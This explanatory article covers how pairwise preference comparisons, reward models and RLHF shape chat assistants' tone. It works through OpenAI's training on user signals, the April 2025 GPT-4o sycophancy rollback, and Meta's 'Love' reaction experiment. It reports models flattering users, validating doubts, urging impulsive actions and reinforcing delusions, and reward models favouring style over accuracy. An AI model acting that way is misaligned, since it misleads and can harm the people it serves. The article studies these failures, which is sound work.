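# Side-by-side response comparison in the training of chat assistants: what it measures and how it shapes their tone

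## How a choice between two responses becomes training

In side-by-side response comparison, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers collect very large numbers of these choices, from paid workers or from users inside the product, and use them to rank chat assistants and train new versions. A person can prefer a response for its content or for its style (its length, formatting, wording and tone), and the record of the choice does not separate the two. The comparisons therefore shape both the content and the style of an assistant's responses.

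A chat assistant starts out as a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may simply add more questions about capitals. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the further training into three kinds. Developers give the model example answers to imitate, tune it on people's preferences, and reward it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Preference tuning trains the model to produce responses like those that people chose in comparisons, and Lambert describes it as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify.

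### From a prompt to a recorded choice

A lot of later work follows the method OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The researchers then generated several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts and asked the contractors to rank them.

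Running the same prompt twice through one language model usually yields two different responses, because the software draws each word at random from the probabilities the model gives to every possible next word. To save effort, Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, which count as 36 comparisons in training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta instead drew the two responses from two different models, partly to make the data more varied. This matters for tone because two responses from one model tend to share its habits, and a habit present in both cannot affect which of them wins.

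A careful interface hides the source of each response and shows the two in random order, so that a reader's bias towards the first response isn't mistaken for a preference. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where anyone can type a prompt and vote on the responses of two anonymous models. The site picks the pair at random and reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters who cannot decide may keep chatting, or press "tie" or "both are bad".

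Raters (anyone who makes such a choice, worker or user) can also give a graded answer. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie. Meta's raters picked one of four strengths, from "significantly better" down to "marginally better". *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers often reduce each answer to one chosen and one rejected response, so most of this gradation is lost before training. Meta kept some of it in one variant described in its earlier report, *Llama 2* (2023), which turned the four grades into margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so that a clear winner had to end up further ahead of the loser than a marginal one. For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margins and trained only on pairs where the rater had called the winner "better" or "significantly better". That filter probably removes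 many slight preferences of taste, but a rater can still find a response significantly better because of its manner.

A paid rater's recorded preference is partly the company's, because employers usually give raters detailed instructions on which styles and values to favour. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own project, in which they wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

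### The reward model

Even a very large set of choices covers a tiny share of the responses a model could write, and training needs a verdict on each new one. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response raters would prefer. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score r. What ties these scores to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into one score per item:

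`P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)`

The sigmoid function, `sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))`, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the prediction is that 73 raters in 100 would pick A. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

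Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice. In the example, this quantity is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so an unexpected choice shifts the scores more.

The formula gives each response to a prompt a single score for all raters. A 73-to-27 split produces the same scores whether every rater wavers or two groups firmly disagree, and in the second case the scores follow the larger group. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but to save money they had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Their reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data was used in training 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time.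 Both figures are close to the contractors' own rate of agreement.

A reward model can predict human choices well on average and still rely on the wrong cues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Across these pairs, the features correlated weakly and negatively with the human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). The human judgements cover only a hundred pairs per feature, and the four reward models in the study were all trained on one public data collection, so the figures may not apply to commercial systems. Still, a reward model can evidently favour a style more than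 human raters do.

### Training on the score

The rest of the process can run without people. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm uses the score as a reward signal, adjusting the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

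Left unchecked, it can go badly wrong. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and floods of special characters among the results. The trouble is that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and a language model that chases the score soon leaves that territory. Developers therefore maximise the average score minus a penalty, which is a constant β (beta) times the distance between the model in training and the model it started from. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the best possible solution to this problem:

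`π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β)`

Here x is the prompt and y is a response. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would write y, and π*(y|x) is the probability after ideal training. Ideal training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score. The sign ∝ ("proportional to") means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

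β decides how much the score matters. If it is large, the factors all lie close together and the model stays near its starting point. If it is small, probability gathers on whatever scores highest, and the original model hardly counts. The score sits in an exponent, so even a modest edge for one way of writing can make it much more frequent. The starting model matters too: a response it would almost never write needs an enormous score to become common. Preference tuning mostly brings forward manners that the model already had. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the direction is the same.

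Direct preference optimization rearranges the formula so that a response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a second term. The second term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels out when the scores are put into the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can then train the language model directly on the recorded choices, with the same optimum and no separate reward model. Meta used this method for Llama 3 in six rounds, with β set to 0.1, and collected new comparisons in each round.

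As of 2026, preference tuning is one part of a longer process. Lambert describes pipelines in which companies train several specialist models and merge their skills into a final one, and in which language models make many of the comparisons, although the leading laboratories still treat human choices as a competitive advantage. The example answers also affect tone, and developers edit those by hand. Meta's engineers found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in their data and wrote rules to reduce them. Because training has so many parts, an outsider usually cannot tell from the finished product whether an assistant's frequent use of a phrase comes from the comparisons, the examples, or both.

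### Comparisons, A/B tests and thumbs

Companies also learn about their assistants from two other kinds of feedback, and people easily confuse them with comparisons.

A side-by-side comparison holds the person and the prompt fixed and varies only the response, which makes it sensitive to small differences. A slightly warmer opening line can change which response a person chooses, and the effect will show with enough choices. But the comparison covers a single exchange, so it cannot show what happens when somebody uses the warmer assistant for a month. It also cannot distinguish a choice between two poor responses from a choice between two good ones, unless the interface has an option to record this.

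In an A/B test, two groups of users get different models, and the company compares the groups' ratings and behaviour, such as how long people talk to the assistant or whether they come back. No user sees both models, and nobody has to state a preference. A test that runs long enough can pick up effects that build over time, such as users tiring of a mannerism. If the two models differ in many ways, the test cannot show which difference mattered. More use also does not necessarily mean more benefit. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business customer who wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want.

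Thumbs feedback is a user's approval or disapproval of a single response shown on its own. Lambert calls it one of the most common techniques for models in public use, and some algorithms train on it directly. It works well for finding responses that clearly failed or delighted the user. However, it comes only from users who feel moved to press the button, and a thumbs-up does not show whether the same user would have preferred a plainer or more accurate response.

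When OpenAI shows a ChatGPT user two responses and asks for a choice, it is making a side-by-side comparison, because one person sees both responses. Lambert likens these prompts to the way technology companies A/B test new features, but in an A/B test each person sees only one version.

### What a single choice records

A comparison records which of two responses a particular person liked better when reading them at a particular moment. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

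The comparison also doesn't record whether the answer helped anyone. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had not written most of the prompts and could not see how a response would be used. The researchers asked them for a while to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much guessing about later use. A user who compares responses inside a product knows why they asked the question, but still chooses before sending the drafted email or trying the suggested repair. A compliment that pleases on first reading may also become annoying by the fiftieth conversation, and a choice made on first reading cannot capture that.

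These gaps leave room for sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use the word for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In a chat assistant, this means agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes the response less accurate or candid. They found that people and reward models both sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one. Someone who holds a mistaken belief has no reason, while reading, to mark down a response that confirms it. Lambert, relaying a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the responses. Separating the two roles might reduce flattery, but it would make it impractical to collect choices over a long conversation, because somebody has to pick a response before the next turn can begin.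 When users compare responses inside a product, the same person fills both roles by design.

Raters can also pass on a habit that came from their instructions. Someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density, and then said the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told their contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned to score it highly. They present this explanation as untested, but each step in it is plausible.

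### Why developers compare anyway

The usual alternative is to ask for a score, but raters use scales differently, and one may give a seven to a response that another gives a five. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise voting because it is difficult to set a grading standard that so many users would all apply alike. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also presents comparisons as the remedy for inconsistent reward values. A person who cannot decide whether a response deserves a six or a seven can often tell at once which of two responses is better. Recognising a good answer is also far easier than writing one, so comparisons let raters guide a model on tasks they could not do well themselves.

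The training improved more than tone. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the responses of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Tone alone could explain that preference, but InstructGPT models also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 did (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Part of that improvement came from the example answers, since the InstructGPT models were trained on both example answers and comparisons.

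Style can also be part of what makes an answer good. A recipe in numbered steps is easier to cook from than the same recipe in one long paragraph. Lambert objects to critics who dismiss RLHF as "just style", arguing that style is bound up with the information itself and that a retold story can be worth a new book. To show what the training does, Lambert compares how two versions of the open model Tülu 3 explain RLHF. Before preference tuning, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. Afterwards, it gave a longer answer with similar information in numbered points with bold labels, followed by lists of applications and challenges. Some readers will find the second version easier to use, while others will find it padded. Lambert attributes the extra length to raters who judge quickly, to whom longer answers can feel more thorough, and to training that matches the average preference of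 many raters, which may differ from a particular reader's.

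## ChatGPT's comparison prompts and the training of GPT-4o

OpenAI also collects comparisons from ChatGPT users. ChatGPT occasionally shows two responses to a message, and the user can pick one. Unlike the contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT, these users are unpaid, get no instructions, and opened ChatGPT to do something else.

### What the user sees

In the post *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* on OpenAI's forum, a user copied the on-screen text: a notice that the user is giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT, the question "Which response do you prefer?" and a warning that the responses may take a moment to load. In what seems to be an older version, which another user attacked in the post *Stupid Feature*, the same question came with the line "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The notice about a new version suggests that some of these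 comparisons test a candidate model against the current one, in which case one click could serve as both a test result and training data.

Neither text includes a question about why the user prefers a response or whether either response is correct. The user who wrote *Stupid Feature* complained of having to choose between two wrong answers. The user also reported once getting two answers that were practically identical except for a capital letter at the start, which would make the choice between them random.

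*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's feedback interface as of May 2023. Users could give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and explain their rating in a text box. They could also ask for a second response and mark it as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, ChatGPT was also asking some users to choose between two responses. The better-or-worse rating is a comparison too, but it comes from users who asked for a second response, probably often because the first disappointed them. It was also sometimes requested in error. Ibrahim, in *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, reports having to rate a second response when the first had never loaded.

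Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that users cannot change their feedback after submitting it, even if the advice they picked turns out not to work.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company trains on users' conversations unless they opt out, and that even after opting out, a user who gives feedback may allow the entire conversation to be used for training. The page gives thumbs ratings as its example of feedback and does not mention comparisons, so an opted-out user cannot tell from it whether picking a response has the same effect. Google's *Feedback policies* is a little more open about comparisons. It says that users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, may occasionally see two responses side by side, and that their choices help Google understand which outputs people find most helpful.

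### The Wall Street Journal's account

The most detailed public account of how OpenAI used these choices is a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Schechner and colleagues write that GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, did so well with the public largely because OpenAI had trained it on "user signals", a distillation of people's choices in head-to-head comparisons. ChatGPT showed these comparisons millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the reporters that OpenAI called the approach LUPO internally, short for "local user preference optimization".

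Even at one million comparisons a day, OpenAI would gather about thirty times as many in a day as InstructGPT had prompts in its whole ranking set. How OpenAI used these choices in training is less clear. One person who worked on the model told the reporters, "You are training a language model to copy the users". The person added that one can then put the result into an algorithm and "max out the score". This sounds like a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, but the reporters do not name the algorithm or explain what "local" refers to.

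According to the same article, prerelease versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. OpenAI then put an anonymous version on LM Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, where it did far better than expected. Engineers kept using the signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

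The account does not quite show that the comparisons improved only the manner of GPT-4o's responses. Tests of science and reasoning do not measure how well a model drafts an email or explains a recipe, so comparisons could have improved those skills without changing the test scores. The success on LM Arena isn't independent evidence of quality, because votes there are also side-by-side choices, and a model trained on such choices should do well there. The reporters give no scores, and their sources are anonymous. If the sources are right, user choices can make a model much more popular without making it noticeably better at science.

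Schechner and colleagues also describe a large rise in engagement, which OpenAI tracked on internal dashboards of daily active users. One person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. The rise suggests that the kinds of responses users chose in individual comparisons did not discourage people from using ChatGPT, at least during the period the dashboards covered. The reporters still partly blame the shift to user feedback for the model's sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update in April 2025.

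OpenAI has confirmed parts of this in general terms. It told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not influence future models too strongly, and a spokeswoman said that the company balances such feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing. Both statements imply that user feedback is part of the training. Digital Trends' *There's something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) reports that, as early as August 2024, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o that it had found users tended to prefer, but did not specify what had changed. The name LUPO, the millions of comparisons a day and the flat science results appear to come only from the Journal's sources.

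### User signals after GPT-4o

In late 2025, soon after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on LM Arena, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "code red" memo about improving ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) dates the memo to Monday, 1 December. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman wrote that the way to improve the model was "better use of user signals", and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. The reporters explain that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to evaluations by professionals. One-click feedback could mean thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as well as comparisons, so the memo is not necessarily a call for more LUPO. But LM Arena ranks models by side-by-side votes, so trying to top it gave OpenAI an obvious reason to train on such votes.

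OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes one use of preference data. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that decides whether a quick model or a slower reasoning model should handle a message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on several signals: when users switch models, "preference rates for responses", and measured correctness. It does not define preference rates, which might come from comparisons or from other feedback. The router only chooses which model writes the response, whereas LUPO, as the Journal's sources describe it, changed the writing of the model itself. Routing can still change ChatGPT's tone. If people prefer the quick model's answers to casual questions, the router can learn to send more of those questions to that model, which writes differently from the reasoning model.

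OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but user feedback still shapes the tone of its successors. OpenAI writes in its *Model Release Notes* that the later GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, but does not specify there which kind of feedback it used.

### Who answers, and how carefully

In May 2025, a ChatGPT user complained on OpenAI's forum about side-by-side comparisons on an iPad, which the post calls "A/B testing" (Young, 2025, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*). The two responses appeared in narrow panes that cut off a few characters at each edge, so Young had to scroll sideways repeatedly to read them. When pressed for time, Young skipped both responses or picked one at random. The comparisons also interrupted long pieces of work, and one appeared late at night in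 a conversation about a parent's illness. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how often such problems occur, but it illustrates several reasons a recorded choice may not reflect a considered preference.

Random picks do less harm than Young feared. Suppose 70% of careful readers prefer response A, and 30% of the people who answer click at random. Response A then wins 64% of the choices (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.58, but A is still ahead, and with millions of choices a day OpenAI can easily tell 64% from 50%. A forum user who wrote *I like the way you had it before* used to press "1" to make the comparison go away. This habit also adds only random noise, as long as ChatGPT shuffles which response comes first.

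Shortcuts that many hurried people share are worse, because they bias the results in the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of users judge by the opening lines, and 80% of them pick the response that starts more warmly. The other 60% read everything, and only 45% of them pick that response. It still wins 59% of the choices, although most of the people who read both responses preferred the other one. Collecting more choices would make the 59% figure more precise without removing the bias. OpenAI has not published how much of each response people read before choosing. But cramped panes and an interrupted task both encourage people to stop after a few lines, and chat assistants usually put their greetings and compliments in the opening.

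Some people don't answer at all. The user who asked for an opt-out deletes the chat when a comparison appears. If people who refuse have different tastes from those who answer, for instance because they are in a hurry and want short responses, the data will underrepresent those tastes. Someone who skips after seeing two long, awkward responses also removes that pair from the data, so the remaining choices come disproportionately from pairs that were easy to read.

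This problem is worse for thumbs feedback, because users must think of giving it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant at Google through about 36,000 turns of conversation. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 of those turns, or 0.6%. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users, daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have given thumbs feedback, and the most common reason people gave for never giving any feedback was that they hadn't known they could. Comparisons appear unprompted, so they probably reach many people who would never give thumbs feedback. OpenAI has not published how many of these people answer, or how it chooses who sees a comparison.

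Young's late-night comparison appeared in a Temporary Chat, a type of chat that OpenAI promises on its help page not to use for training. The published rules do not make clear whether Young's choice went unused or whether OpenAI treats such a choice as feedback that overrides this promise, as feedback can override an opt-out.

### Comparisons inside Scale AI's chat app

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a very similar design in detail. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a chat application that gives users access to models from many companies. It ranks the models by comparisons that appear in the middle of ordinary conversations.

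The application occasionally offers the user a comparison. The user can decline only before any response is visible, so nobody can drop out because the responses look tedious. One response comes from the user's current model and the other from a hidden opponent. The software tends to select pairs of models for which the results are still uncertain, which keeps the most popular model from dominating the data. Both responses appear as the models write them, without names. The user then chooses "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad", and the application reveals the names only after that choice. The conversation continues from the winning response, or from the current model's response after a tie, and the application suggests switching to the winner.

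Users have a practical reason to choose well, since they have to work with the response they pick. But their choice covers only one turn, not how the rest of the conversation goes.

Scale AI also tries to separate a model's abilities from its style. To the Bradley-Terry formula it adds a term for differences in presentation:

`P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ·φ)`

Here β is the strength of a model across all its comparisons. φ contains three differences between the two responses: their length, their number of Markdown elements (such as headings, lists and bold text) and their loading time. γ contains a weight for each difference, which Scale AI estimates from the data. If longer responses tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the length weight accounts for that advantage, so less of it counts toward a wordy model's β. Another term accounts for any advantage or disadvantage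 of being the model already in the conversation.

The response on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also favoured richer formatting. With all three controls in place, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often returned text without Markdown, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone.

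These figures don't prove that people like length for its own sake. A response that is 1,500 words longer may contain something the user needed, in which case the adjustment wrongly lowers the model's score. The controls also leave out most of what people mean by tone. If two responses match in length, formatting and speed but only one opens with a compliment, the formula attributes the compliment's whole effect to the model's strength.

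Scale AI's users are not very representative of the public either. About 89% had attended or were attending university, according to a classification based on their résumés, and their median age was 31. However, 95% of the comparisons came from people who each made fewer than 20, so the results do not depend on a few enthusiasts.

### Loading time

Scale AI's third control unexpectedly showed that users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. The company suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Models that reason at length before answering are slow, and they may also give better answers to hard questions.

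A French experiment separates these explanations better. The French Ministry of Culture runs a public site where visitors read two anonymous responses side by side and can vote for one (*compar:IA*, 2026). In March 2026, the site began choosing at random between a new response and a stored one whenever a visitor opened with a prompt that the chosen model had answered before. New responses appeared as the model wrote them, while stored responses filled the screen almost at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used this random assignment to measure how delivery affected votes.

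For the same prompt, displaying a stored response instantly lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote (one that wasn't a tie) by about 26 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also compared 265 texts that had been shown both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded on screen and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often. This complicates Young's proposal that OpenAI add a comment field, because people may give reasons about the content for a preference that the display produced.

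Users gave no such credit to responses that took longer to arrive. In 324,029 conversations on the French site, Chen and colleagues looked at responses that were slow because the model's provider was busy, which has little to do with how good a response is. Their estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points in the vote for each doubling of the wait. Scale AI's pattern therefore probably reflects differences between slow and fast models rather than a preference for delay, though Scale AI's users and application are different.

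Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. A vote between two equally slow responses cannot measure this effect, but an A/B test of a faster model could.

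## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A/B tests can also miss problems. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o partly because it had done well in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily. In a detailed account of what went wrong, OpenAI mainly suspected thumbs feedback, which it had used as a reward in training. Side-by-side comparisons came later, among the measures that supported the launch.

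### From the rollout to the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users objected to unearned flattery and to being told they were geniuses. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

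The update had problems more serious than flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, acknowledges that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts. A developer can change these instructions without retraining the model, but they usually affect its behaviour less than training does. Willison, a software developer who followed the episode on a personal blog, described the change as a temporary fix. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. The restoration took about 24 hours.

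### OpenAI's diagnosis

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer post of 2 May explains that during reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response on several reward signals, covering such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The weight of each signal helps determine how the finished model behaves.

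The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with fresher training data and changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so the new signal probably made the model even more agreeable.

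An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the candid response scores higher, 0.93 to 0.62. If its share falls to 50%, the flattering response scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Under the formula for ideal training, with β at 0.1, the first set of weights multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the candid response rather than the flattering one by 22, while the second set divides those odds by 1.6.

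OpenAI has not published the actual weights of its reward signals or explained what the primary signal consists of. Comparisons were limiting the flattery if that signal came from a reward model trained on them, but they may have had no such role if it came from written rules or expert judgements.

The diagnosis is also tentative. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and writes only that each change "may have played a part". Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The post gives no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the clearest test. The two statements also don't fully agree. The first describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, but the second presents the thumbs-based reward signal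 as an addition in this update. Perhaps earlier models used the same data in another way.

In the post, OpenAI describes side-by-side comparisons only as a way to test models. Before a launch, it gives a candidate model to a small group of users and looks at their thumbs feedback, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. The comparisons therefore helped OpenAI decide whether to release the finished model. The post does not mention LUPO, the training on users' comparisons that the Wall Street Journal's sources described.

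### Why the tests favoured the update

Thumbs ratings were unlikely to reveal the problem, because OpenAI had just trained the model on them. Good ratings in the A/B test would have shown that the training had worked, but not that the responses were better for users.

The comparisons came from a separate judgement but had a similar weakness. Sycophancy is easiest to recognise as a pattern across many conversations. A user told that their business idea has potential may be reading a fair assessment, and cannot see that ChatGPT is just as encouraging about a plan to sell soggy cereal. After the launch, people could post their conversations and compare them, which may be one reason the public quickly noticed what the test had missed.

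None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. Its offline evaluations of behaviour, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally produced good results. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the approval process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, not flattery of ordinary users who ask for an opinion on, for example, a business plan.

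OpenAI also has people try out each new model by hand, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest mistake of the episode was that OpenAI trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

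The A/B test results and the expert testers' concerns were compatible. The test measured whether people liked the model, while the testers judged whether it behaved as OpenAI intended. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and a model can break them and still be popular. There was still a reasonable case for trusting the A/B test, because expert testers are few, their tastes may differ from the public's, and a judgment like "slightly off" is hard to weigh against data from real users.

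### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reported that engineers had produced many candidates for the April update and chosen a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety evaluations. A version known internally as HH clearly won the A/B test of these finalists. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's post mentions usage patterns but does not give daily return as a reason for the launch.

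Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in validating users. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, some staff had named the problem before the launch. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, unless the discussion never reached the formal test results.

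The two accounts broadly agree on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. That description fits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, but it would also fit side-by-side comparisons.

The accounts differ more over the version OpenAI restored. OpenAI said this version had "more balanced" behaviour. According to the reporters, it was an update from late March, known internally as GG, and was also sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included GG. OpenAI kept GG anyway because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

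GG, the version before HH, already flattered users, which weakens any explanation that rests on the April thumbs signal alone. If OpenAI introduced that signal with HH, something in the earlier training must have contributed to GG's sycophancy. Training on comparisons is one candidate, but neither account establishes that it was a cause.

The distinction between HH and GG also matters for judging harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it probably cannot account for most of these cases. The reporters describe ChatGPT reinforcing some people's delusions throughout the spring and summer, long after the rollback.

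### Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions

OpenAI changed several things at once. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test of the same general mechanism, in which Meta varied the weight of a single feedback signal and kept the rest of the training the same.

The signal was the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response by pressing and holding it. It works like a thumbs-up, and users gave it to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A heart ratio ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of returning that week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the product may have given more hearts.

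Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, called the Love score. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), which were scored by reward models trained on experts' comparisons. In an A/B test, they randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

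| Version | Weight of Love score | Hearts per million prompts (approx.) | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. That difference is far too large to be chance, but it amounts to only about 280 more hearts per million prompts. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

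Both versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their responses stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.25 means experts would choose the baseline's response about 56% of the time, a modest loss per response that would affect a great many responses.

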